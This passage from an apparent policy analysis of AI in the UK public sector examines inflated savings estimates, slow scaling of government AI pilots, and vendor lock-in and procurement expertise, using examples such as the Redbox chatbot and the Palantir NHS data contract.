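National estimates are even further from measured results. Macon-Cooney, Kakkad and colleagues (2024), in *Governing in the Age of AI*, put the gain to the British public sector at £40 billion a year. The Tony Blair Institute, the former prime minister's think tank, produced the report with Faculty, an AI company. Both were among the initial members of a Treasury advisory group on scaling up AI, according to Dunton (2026), in *People Survey 2025*.

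Connected by Data's *Saving money with AI in the UK public sector* reconstructs the calculation behind the £40 billion figure. The public sector spends £176 billion a year on staff, and officials had estimated that AI could automate about a third of tasks. A third of the pay bill is roughly £58 billion, and subtracting the cost of the systems leaves £40 billion. When answering a parliamentary question on the subject, the government gave a figure of only £4.8 billion a year. Connected by Data found no published report of the official analysis.

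The two figures differ so much mainly because the smaller one covers only the civil service, which employs about half a million of the roughly six million people in the public sector. The smaller, official figure comes to about £9,000 a year for each civil servant, and the larger one, before costs, comes to just under £10,000 for each public sector worker, so the official figure is only slightly lower per person. The £40 billion depends on nurses, teachers and police officers having about as much work that AI can take over as office workers do.

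The government extrapolated in the same way when it separately estimated that all digitisation could save £45 billion a year. According to Civil Service World's *Automating ‘routine tasks’ could save £36bn a year, DSIT minister says*, a minister said that officials had scaled up an analysis of the civil service to the wider public sector. She attributed £36 billion to automating routine tasks, £4 billion to moving services online and £10 billion to reducing fraud, which adds up to £50 billion, £5 billion more than the estimate. Even within the civil service, the share of routine work varies from 62% for the most junior grade to 48% for executive officers, according to Government Transformation's *Government estimates AI could do 62% of administrative assistant's work*.

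Measured savings are much smaller so far. According to an answer published by UK Parliament, staff in 12 departments who tried an AI assistant saved an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 6% of a working day. Saving time also doesn't necessarily save money. Connected by Data expects services with backlogs to use the time to work through them, which is good for citizens but doesn't reduce the pay bill.

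### Pilots that work and services that don't change

The government tested its approach through the AI Exemplars, a set of projects across departments. Ten months after announcing them, the Government Digital Service (GDS) reported in *What we learned from the Prime Minister's AI Exemplars programme* (2026) that departments could find good uses for AI and pilot them. Tools in the probation service had summarised over 150,000 meetings. But successes spread slowly because teams struggled to show early benefits, get through procurement and prepare their data. Several departments were also duplicating each other's work. GDS now plans fewer, larger projects, such as a national AI tutoring programme, and wants to remove shared barriers once instead of project by project.

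The organisation is describing its own programme, and it mostly reports use rather than results. But its admission that scaling was slow is credible, because it had good reason to report the opposite.

Hoskins offers a way to diagnose such problems before a project starts. His framework lists twelve capabilities, and an organisation or sector can rate itself on each from "inadequate" to "outstanding":

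- Five are within one organisation's control: learning from its own performance, planning and setting priorities, developing new ways of working, managing risk, and managing suppliers.
- Seven need action across a sector: building networks, showing which partners are reliable, funding research, handling failure, keeping up pressure for productivity, supplying skilled people, and spreading good practice.

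The most useful idea in Hoskins's framework concerns bottlenecks. If a planning office has too few planners to review complex applications, a better online form won't produce decisions any faster. AI can also create a new bottleneck. Police officers who use it to write up witness statements may save time, but if the statements are less accurate, prosecutors have to check them and courts have to hear the challenges. Hoskins built the framework from existing research and case studies. He has not shown that organisations with high ratings get more from AI, so the framework works better as a checklist than as a prediction.

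### The case for moving now

Macon-Cooney and colleagues think the greater danger is delay. They write that today's AI is "the least able AI will ever be". They argue that better triage could clear a growing backlog of disability benefit claims in ten months or less, for under £100,000 in extra processing costs. On this view, every month a department spends preparing harms people on waiting lists. If a tool saves 1,000 social workers two hours a week each, a year's delay wastes about 90,000 hours of their time. AI should also be compared with the service people get now, which already loses records and makes mistakes.

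Fast progress in AI strengthens the argument. A department that spends two years tidying its data may find that newer models could have worked with the untidy version. Studies of older tools, including the 2021 review that produced the laboratory figure, provide little evidence about current ones. Training may also matter less. Hoskins cites a study of one AI application in which the least experienced workers gained most, because the tool gave them knowledge that only experts had before. Some benefits are not captured by measuring time saved. In ADASS's *Why social care professionals are leading the way in purposeful AI adoption*, a manager at Suffolk County Council said that note-taking had kept them from feeling present in conversations with clients.

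This case is convincing for tools like note-takers, because they need no linked records and a social worker who was in the room can correct the draft. Hoskins also thinks "adequate" capability is enough for a low-risk pilot, and recommends treating early projects as practice for harder ones.

It is much weaker for the tool that predicts falls. A better model still cannot approve a handrail or read hospital records that the council has no right to see. GDS does not list weak models among the barriers. Hoskins also cites a 2024 study by Coyle and Lucy Hampton, which found that computing kept getting rapidly cheaper while national productivity growth slowed. This is consistent with organisations being the constraint but does not prove that they are.

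Macon-Cooney and colleagues also want upfront funding to link data across government, along with changes to how government hires and trains AI specialists. They disagree with Coyle mainly about how much of this has to come first. That depends on how easily staff can spot a tool's mistakes and how much harm undetected mistakes would do.

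## Buying AI from suppliers and building expertise in government

Public bodies buy much of their AI from companies, so someone has to assess each product before social workers use it. *Just outcomes*, the workshop report from the Bennett Institute for Public Policy and the Web Science Institute, warns that many public bodies may lack the skills to do this. A few large American companies largely decide which products exist, and tight budgets push public bodies to adopt them anyway.

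The report mentions the later problems in several different places, but they fit together as a sequence. Suppose the council that wants to prevent falls goes to a supplier:

1. The council has to cut its spending, and the supplier promises savings.
2. Nobody at the council can tell whether the product suits it, so it buys what the supplier offers. If people are falling mainly because handrails take two months to arrive, it did not need a prediction tool at all.
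3. The council hands over its records, and its social workers correct the tool's mistakes. Both make the model better.
4. The supplier keeps the improved model and sells it to other councils, while this council pays the same price as before.
5. When the contract ends, a rival would have to build a new model and retrain the staff, so the council renews.

The result is **vendor lock-in**, which is dependence on one supplier because switching would cost too much or lose data, models or know-how. Suppose the council pays £200,000 a year and a rival offers an equally good tool for £150,000 a year, but switching would cost £300,000. Over a four-year contract, staying would cost £800,000 and moving £900,000. The supplier could raise its price to almost £225,000 a year before the council would save money by leaving. If the council owned the model and kept its records in a standard format, switching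 might cost only £80,000, and the supplier could then charge no more than about £170,000 a year.

A buyer that can't judge a product may also let the supplier choose the product's objective. In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Developing AI for Government* (2018), Danny Buerkli of the Centre for Public Impact describes COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether someone will reoffend. Its developer had built a particular idea of fairness into it. Judges and parole officers who relied on the scores hardly knew this, and the data scientists had not realised they were making a value judgement.

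### What kind of evidence the workshops provide

Coyle and the computer scientist Wendy Hall led the four workshops in the summer and autumn of 2024. Attendees read a short primer before each workshop, and the report summarises the discussions and the research questions that came out of them. Ben Hawes was the report's lead author, and Coyle is one of ten named contributors. The Bennett Institute for Public Policy's press statement, *AI could improve UK public services* (2025), presents the report as Coyle and Hall's, so readers could easily credit them with every idea in it.

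The contributors deliberately left conflicting views unreconciled, and they do not say who made which point or how many people agreed. Their list of attendees includes officials, the NHS, lawyers, consultants, researchers and campaigners, but no AI suppliers. The workshops therefore show what experienced people worry about, but cannot show how often a public body gets locked in or what it costs.

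### Coyle's primer on market failure

In her primer for the fourth workshop, on what Silicon Valley will not do for the public, Coyle argues that digital markets have three features that favour a few large companies. They have large economies of scale, since a model costs a great deal to train but little to supply to one more customer. Their products are non-rival, so one customer's use leaves just as much for everyone else. They also have network effects, which make a service more valuable as more people use it. Coyle sees no reason to expect markets with these features to serve society well, and adds that the public has a further stake because it helps fund AI research.

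The primer explains market concentration better than it explains why public needs go unmet. A dominant company would sell to councils if they paid enough, but the benefits of what a council buys often go to someone else. If a council buys an AI tool that prevents a broken hip, the hospital saves most of the money, so the council will pay less for the tool than it is worth to the public. Participants agreed with Coyle's general claim but admitted that they did not yet know where the gaps in provision were.

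Coyle also cites Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers to support the claim that no finite procedure can solve most social problems. Turing proved a result about mathematics and logic, so this is at best an analogy. Her stronger argument is that most decisions involve conflicting interests, such as those of taxpayers and people who claim benefits, and a supplier has no authority to settle the conflict.

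### Remedies, and whose they are

The workshops' shared conclusions include the idea of an **intelligent customer**, a buyer with enough expertise to specify what it needs, test what it is offered and refuse what does not fit. The report mainly calls for research into what such a buyer must be able to do, but the council's case suggests an answer. The council could withhold 1,000 past cases from the supplier, run the tool on them, and compare the results with those of a simple rule, such as flagging everyone who fell last year. If the tool finds hardly any more of the people who went on to fall than the rule does, the council should not buy it.

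AI also needs checking after delivery. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, a brief from the American think tank CSIS, points out that an AI system's behaviour can drift once it is in use, and that telling whether it works takes specialist judgement. Many buyers don't have time for this, and a United Nations report quoted by Sanchez-Graells in *UN WG on business and human rights' report on AI procurement* found that they have little opportunity to question vendors' claims. Coyle's primer raises the related question of what would give governments the confidence to doubt hype.

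Participants also suggested that when a supplier develops a model with data about a public body's service users, the public body should own the model. This would work well for the falls tool, because the council could give the model to another company to maintain. It would work less well for a chatbot built on a general-purpose model, which no supplier will hand over to a council. The council could still own the test cases, its staff's corrections and any additional training done on its records. But ownership is of little use if nobody at the council can run or update the model.

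Audit clauses would give the buyer a right to inspect the system. *Just outcomes* reports that some institutions already refuse to work with providers that will not show them their code and how it functions. But code alone reveals little about how a machine learning system will behave, so the right to test it on the council's own cases probably matters more. Small councils could share testers, and the report offers as a model the public analysts who test food for the Food Standards Agency.

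Participants in the fourth workshop listed public computing capacity among the things the country might build. Universities and public bodies could use it to train or run models without renting machines from a large technology company. This would make it easier to leave a cloud supplier, although the government would still have to buy the chips from a supplier and employ people who can use them.

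The public option is the remedy most clearly associated with Coyle. She asks in the primer whether a public or non-profit competitor could change the market, and she made this the subject of her last Bayreuth lecture in 2025. Such a service could affect the market without beating its private competitors. If a publicly owned note-taking tool cost councils £100 per social worker, a company charging £300 would have to show that its own was better. Participants proposed studying past cases to see whether this has worked, so even supporters of the idea were treating it as a hypothesis.

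Coyle raises other possibilities as questions, including wider taxation of online advertising. Another is the advance market commitment, in which buyers promise to pay a set price for a product that does not exist yet, provided it meets their specification. Such commitments have encouraged companies to develop vaccines for poor countries. Councils could jointly promise to buy a falls tool that works on their records. A third possibility is setting standards. The common GSM standard made the mobile phone market much larger. Both commitments and standards depend on officials who can write a good specification, so neither can replace expertise.

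### How much expertise government has

The public sector spends over £26 billion a year on digital technology and employs nearly 100,000 digital and data professionals, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *State of digital government review* (2025). But much of the expertise is temporary. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026), a report by a cross-party group of MPs, found that contractors account for 40% of staff costs and earn three times as much as civil servants. If that pay ratio holds throughout, fewer than one in five of these workers is a contractor. When contractors leave, they take much of their knowledge of the systems with them.

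The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, had reached a similar conclusion in its March 2025 report on AI. About half of the digital roles that the civil service advertised in 2024 went unfilled. An estimated 28% of central government's systems were outdated, and 21 of the 72 riskiest had no funding for repairs. Old systems can also lock government into a supplier, because sometimes only the original supplier knows how to get the data out.

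An official reply to that report, the Public Accounts Committee's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026), puts digital staff at about 5% of the civil service and sets a target of 10% by 2030, which means roughly 25,000 more people. According to the letter, departments may be unable to hire permanent digital staff even when they have the need and the money, partly because of the government's own headcount limits. They therefore keep using contractors, and GDS cannot overrule them.

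The shortage is worse among people who buy technology. Only 15 of the government's 6,000 commercial staff managed technology suppliers full time, according to Civil Service World's *MPs ‘must wait’ for answers to concerns about departments’ tech procurement*. A new centre of excellence for digital buying was to have 24 experts, according to Civil Service World's *Government 'lacks capability' to address longstanding digital procurement issues*. By May 2026 more than 5,000 commercial staff had completed some digital training, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Cabinet Office* (2026). But the committee's MPs wrote in their *Letter to the Permanent Secretary at the Cabinet Office* (2026) that it was still unclear how the government would make sure departments had the specialists they needed.

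These figures support the diagnosis in *Just outcomes*, but they cover digital technology in general and do not show that a lack of expertise caused any particular bad purchase. The contracts suggest weak competition. In March 2026 the tax authority signed a ten-year, £472 million deal with Amazon Web Services, the only bidder, according to Computer Weekly's *SIT Committee urges Palantir exit in push to end US cloud grip*.

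### Redbox and the case for buying

The best-known British example used to argue against building AI in-house is Redbox, a chatbot that helped civil servants summarise documents and prepare briefings. The government's AI incubator built it without an outside supplier, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's transparency record, *Redbox*. Users chose which large language model it ran on. The incubator retired the code in December 2025.

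Ian Murray, then digital minister, confirmed the closure to MPs in April 2026, according to Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026). He wrote that "several" of the closed pilots had been superseded by more modern, widely available platforms. He did not say that Redbox was one of them, but it probably was, since Microsoft and other companies sell tools that do the same job. A small public team has little chance of keeping up with those companies.

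The business department at least partly disagreed. Dennen and Chernbumroong (2026) explain in *From Redbox to DBT Assist* that it had spent two years adapting its own version for staff who handle sensitive material, and kept it under a new name. By June 2026 the department was offering staff both this tool and Microsoft's Copilot, according to Parallel Parliament's *Department for Business and Trade* (2026). Having both lets it compare Copilot with its own tool and gives it an alternative if Copilot's price rises.

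Coyle's primer is about needs that the market neglects. Every large company wants a tool that summarises documents, so the case of Redbox does not refute her argument. Extract, which digitises old planning documents, and Consult, which analyses responses to public consultations, are closer to what she had in mind, and the government kept both. But it has not kept every specialised tool, because ministers also closed a chatbot for Citizens Advice advisers and a tool for pharmacists.

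Building AI tools can also teach officials how to buy them, because people who have built a chatbot know which of a supplier's claims to doubt. Laura Gilbert, who used to run the incubator, told MPs in evidence published by UK Parliament that her biggest achievement was recruiting leading technical experts into an almost purely technical team. A comparison between Redbox and Copilot leaves out this expertise, and the government loses it if the team breaks up.

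Some reformers want the state to build shared systems and leave most applications to others. The technology publisher Tim O'Reilly popularised this idea around 2010 as "government as a platform". A British example is GOV.UK Notify, which sends texts, emails and letters for thousands of public services. One team maintains it, so each service doesn't have to buy its own. For AI, the equivalents might be a secure way to reach several companies' models, a common set of tests, and standard formats for records. This division of labour seems the most sensible, because shared systems also make it cheaper to replace the applications that run on them. A department still needs someone who can choose those applications.

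The government planned to publish a strategy in March 2026 on when to build and when to buy, but it paused the work that spring, saying it was concentrating on renegotiating large technology contracts. In the 2018 Bennett collection, Gilles Babinet, then France's digital champion at the European Commission, urged governments to subcontract enthusiastically under strong regulation. But regulators also need people who understand the technology.

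### Whether AI has made building cheaper

AI coding tools have made it much cheaper to write software. In a government trial that ended in February 2025, developers reported saving an average of 56 minutes a day, and the tools have improved greatly since then. A team of five may now be able to build what once required a large contract.

The cost of owning software has fallen less than the cost of writing it, because writing is only part of the work. A hypothetical tool that costs £300,000 to build and £200,000 a year to secure, support and update would cost £1.3 million over five years. If AI cuts the building cost by two-thirds, the total falls by 15%. If AI also cuts the yearly cost by a quarter, the total falls by 35%. Suppliers can use the same coding tools to reduce their own costs, but they may never pass the savings on to customers who can't switch.

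Coding tools could therefore help most when a department wants to leave a supplier. They can help a team understand old code, convert records and rebuild the connections between systems, which account for much of the cost of switching. In the earlier example, cutting that cost from £300,000 to £150,000 would make the rival's offer worth taking. Someone in government would still have to check that the new system pays the right people, and the department might come to depend on the company that sells the coding tool.

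### "Rewiring the state" and British suppliers

In June 2026 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called vendor lock-in one of four barriers to digital government and thought ministers seemed too comfortable with it. The MPs were most worried about Palantir, an American data company. In 2023 Palantir won a seven-year contract for the Federated Data Platform, which connects data across the NHS. Local Government Lawyer's *Vendor lock-in on public sector data is an "unacceptable point of weakness"* reports that the contract is worth £330 million. The committee wants the government to use a break clause in February 2027 and either build a replacement or find a British provider.

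To help British providers grow, the committee drew on a proposal by Aleksei Turobov, a researcher at the Bennett School. According to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Bennett research referenced in House of Commons report* (2026), he proposed reserving an increasing percentage of the public sector's AI spending outside defence for firms that are both British-owned and based in Britain. The committee's own recommendation covers all technology spending, but the minimum share would go to start-ups and smaller companies.

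The proposal makes economic sense. A young company can raise money more easily if it has a large, reliable customer, and the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Navigating AI sovereignty* (2025) suggests that government could be that customer. British ownership may also reduce the risk that American law forces a supplier to hand over data. But departments would sometimes have to turn down a better or cheaper foreign product.

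In its October reply, the government agreed to develop a strategy to end lock-in by strengthening its own capacity and using more open standards, according to UK Parliament's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026). It neither promised to use the Palantir break clause nor ruled it out. It also promised a plan by the end of 2026 for a taskforce on old systems, which *From legacy to leadership* (Ganesharatnam and Hill, 2026) had proposed in May. But ministers said their financial systems could not produce annual figures for departments' digital spending. Without these, nobody could check whether British firms were receiving a fixed share of it.

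Even a share the government could measure would not by itself make it a better buyer. If the council bought its falls tool from a firm in Leeds, the firm could still keep the improved model, and the council would still not know whether the predictions were good. Reserving contracts might even increase the need for expertise, because fewer bidders would give the council fewer products to compare. A supplier's ownership can also change, as it did when Google bought the London AI company DeepMind in 2014.

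Turobov's other work supports this. According to the Bennett School of Public Policy's (2026) summary, access to an AI system does not give a government control if it cannot inspect how the system works. This is equally true of a British system. A reserved contract could build expertise if it required the supplier to work alongside permanent officials, let them test the model and leave them able to run it without the firm. The department would first need permission to hire those officials.
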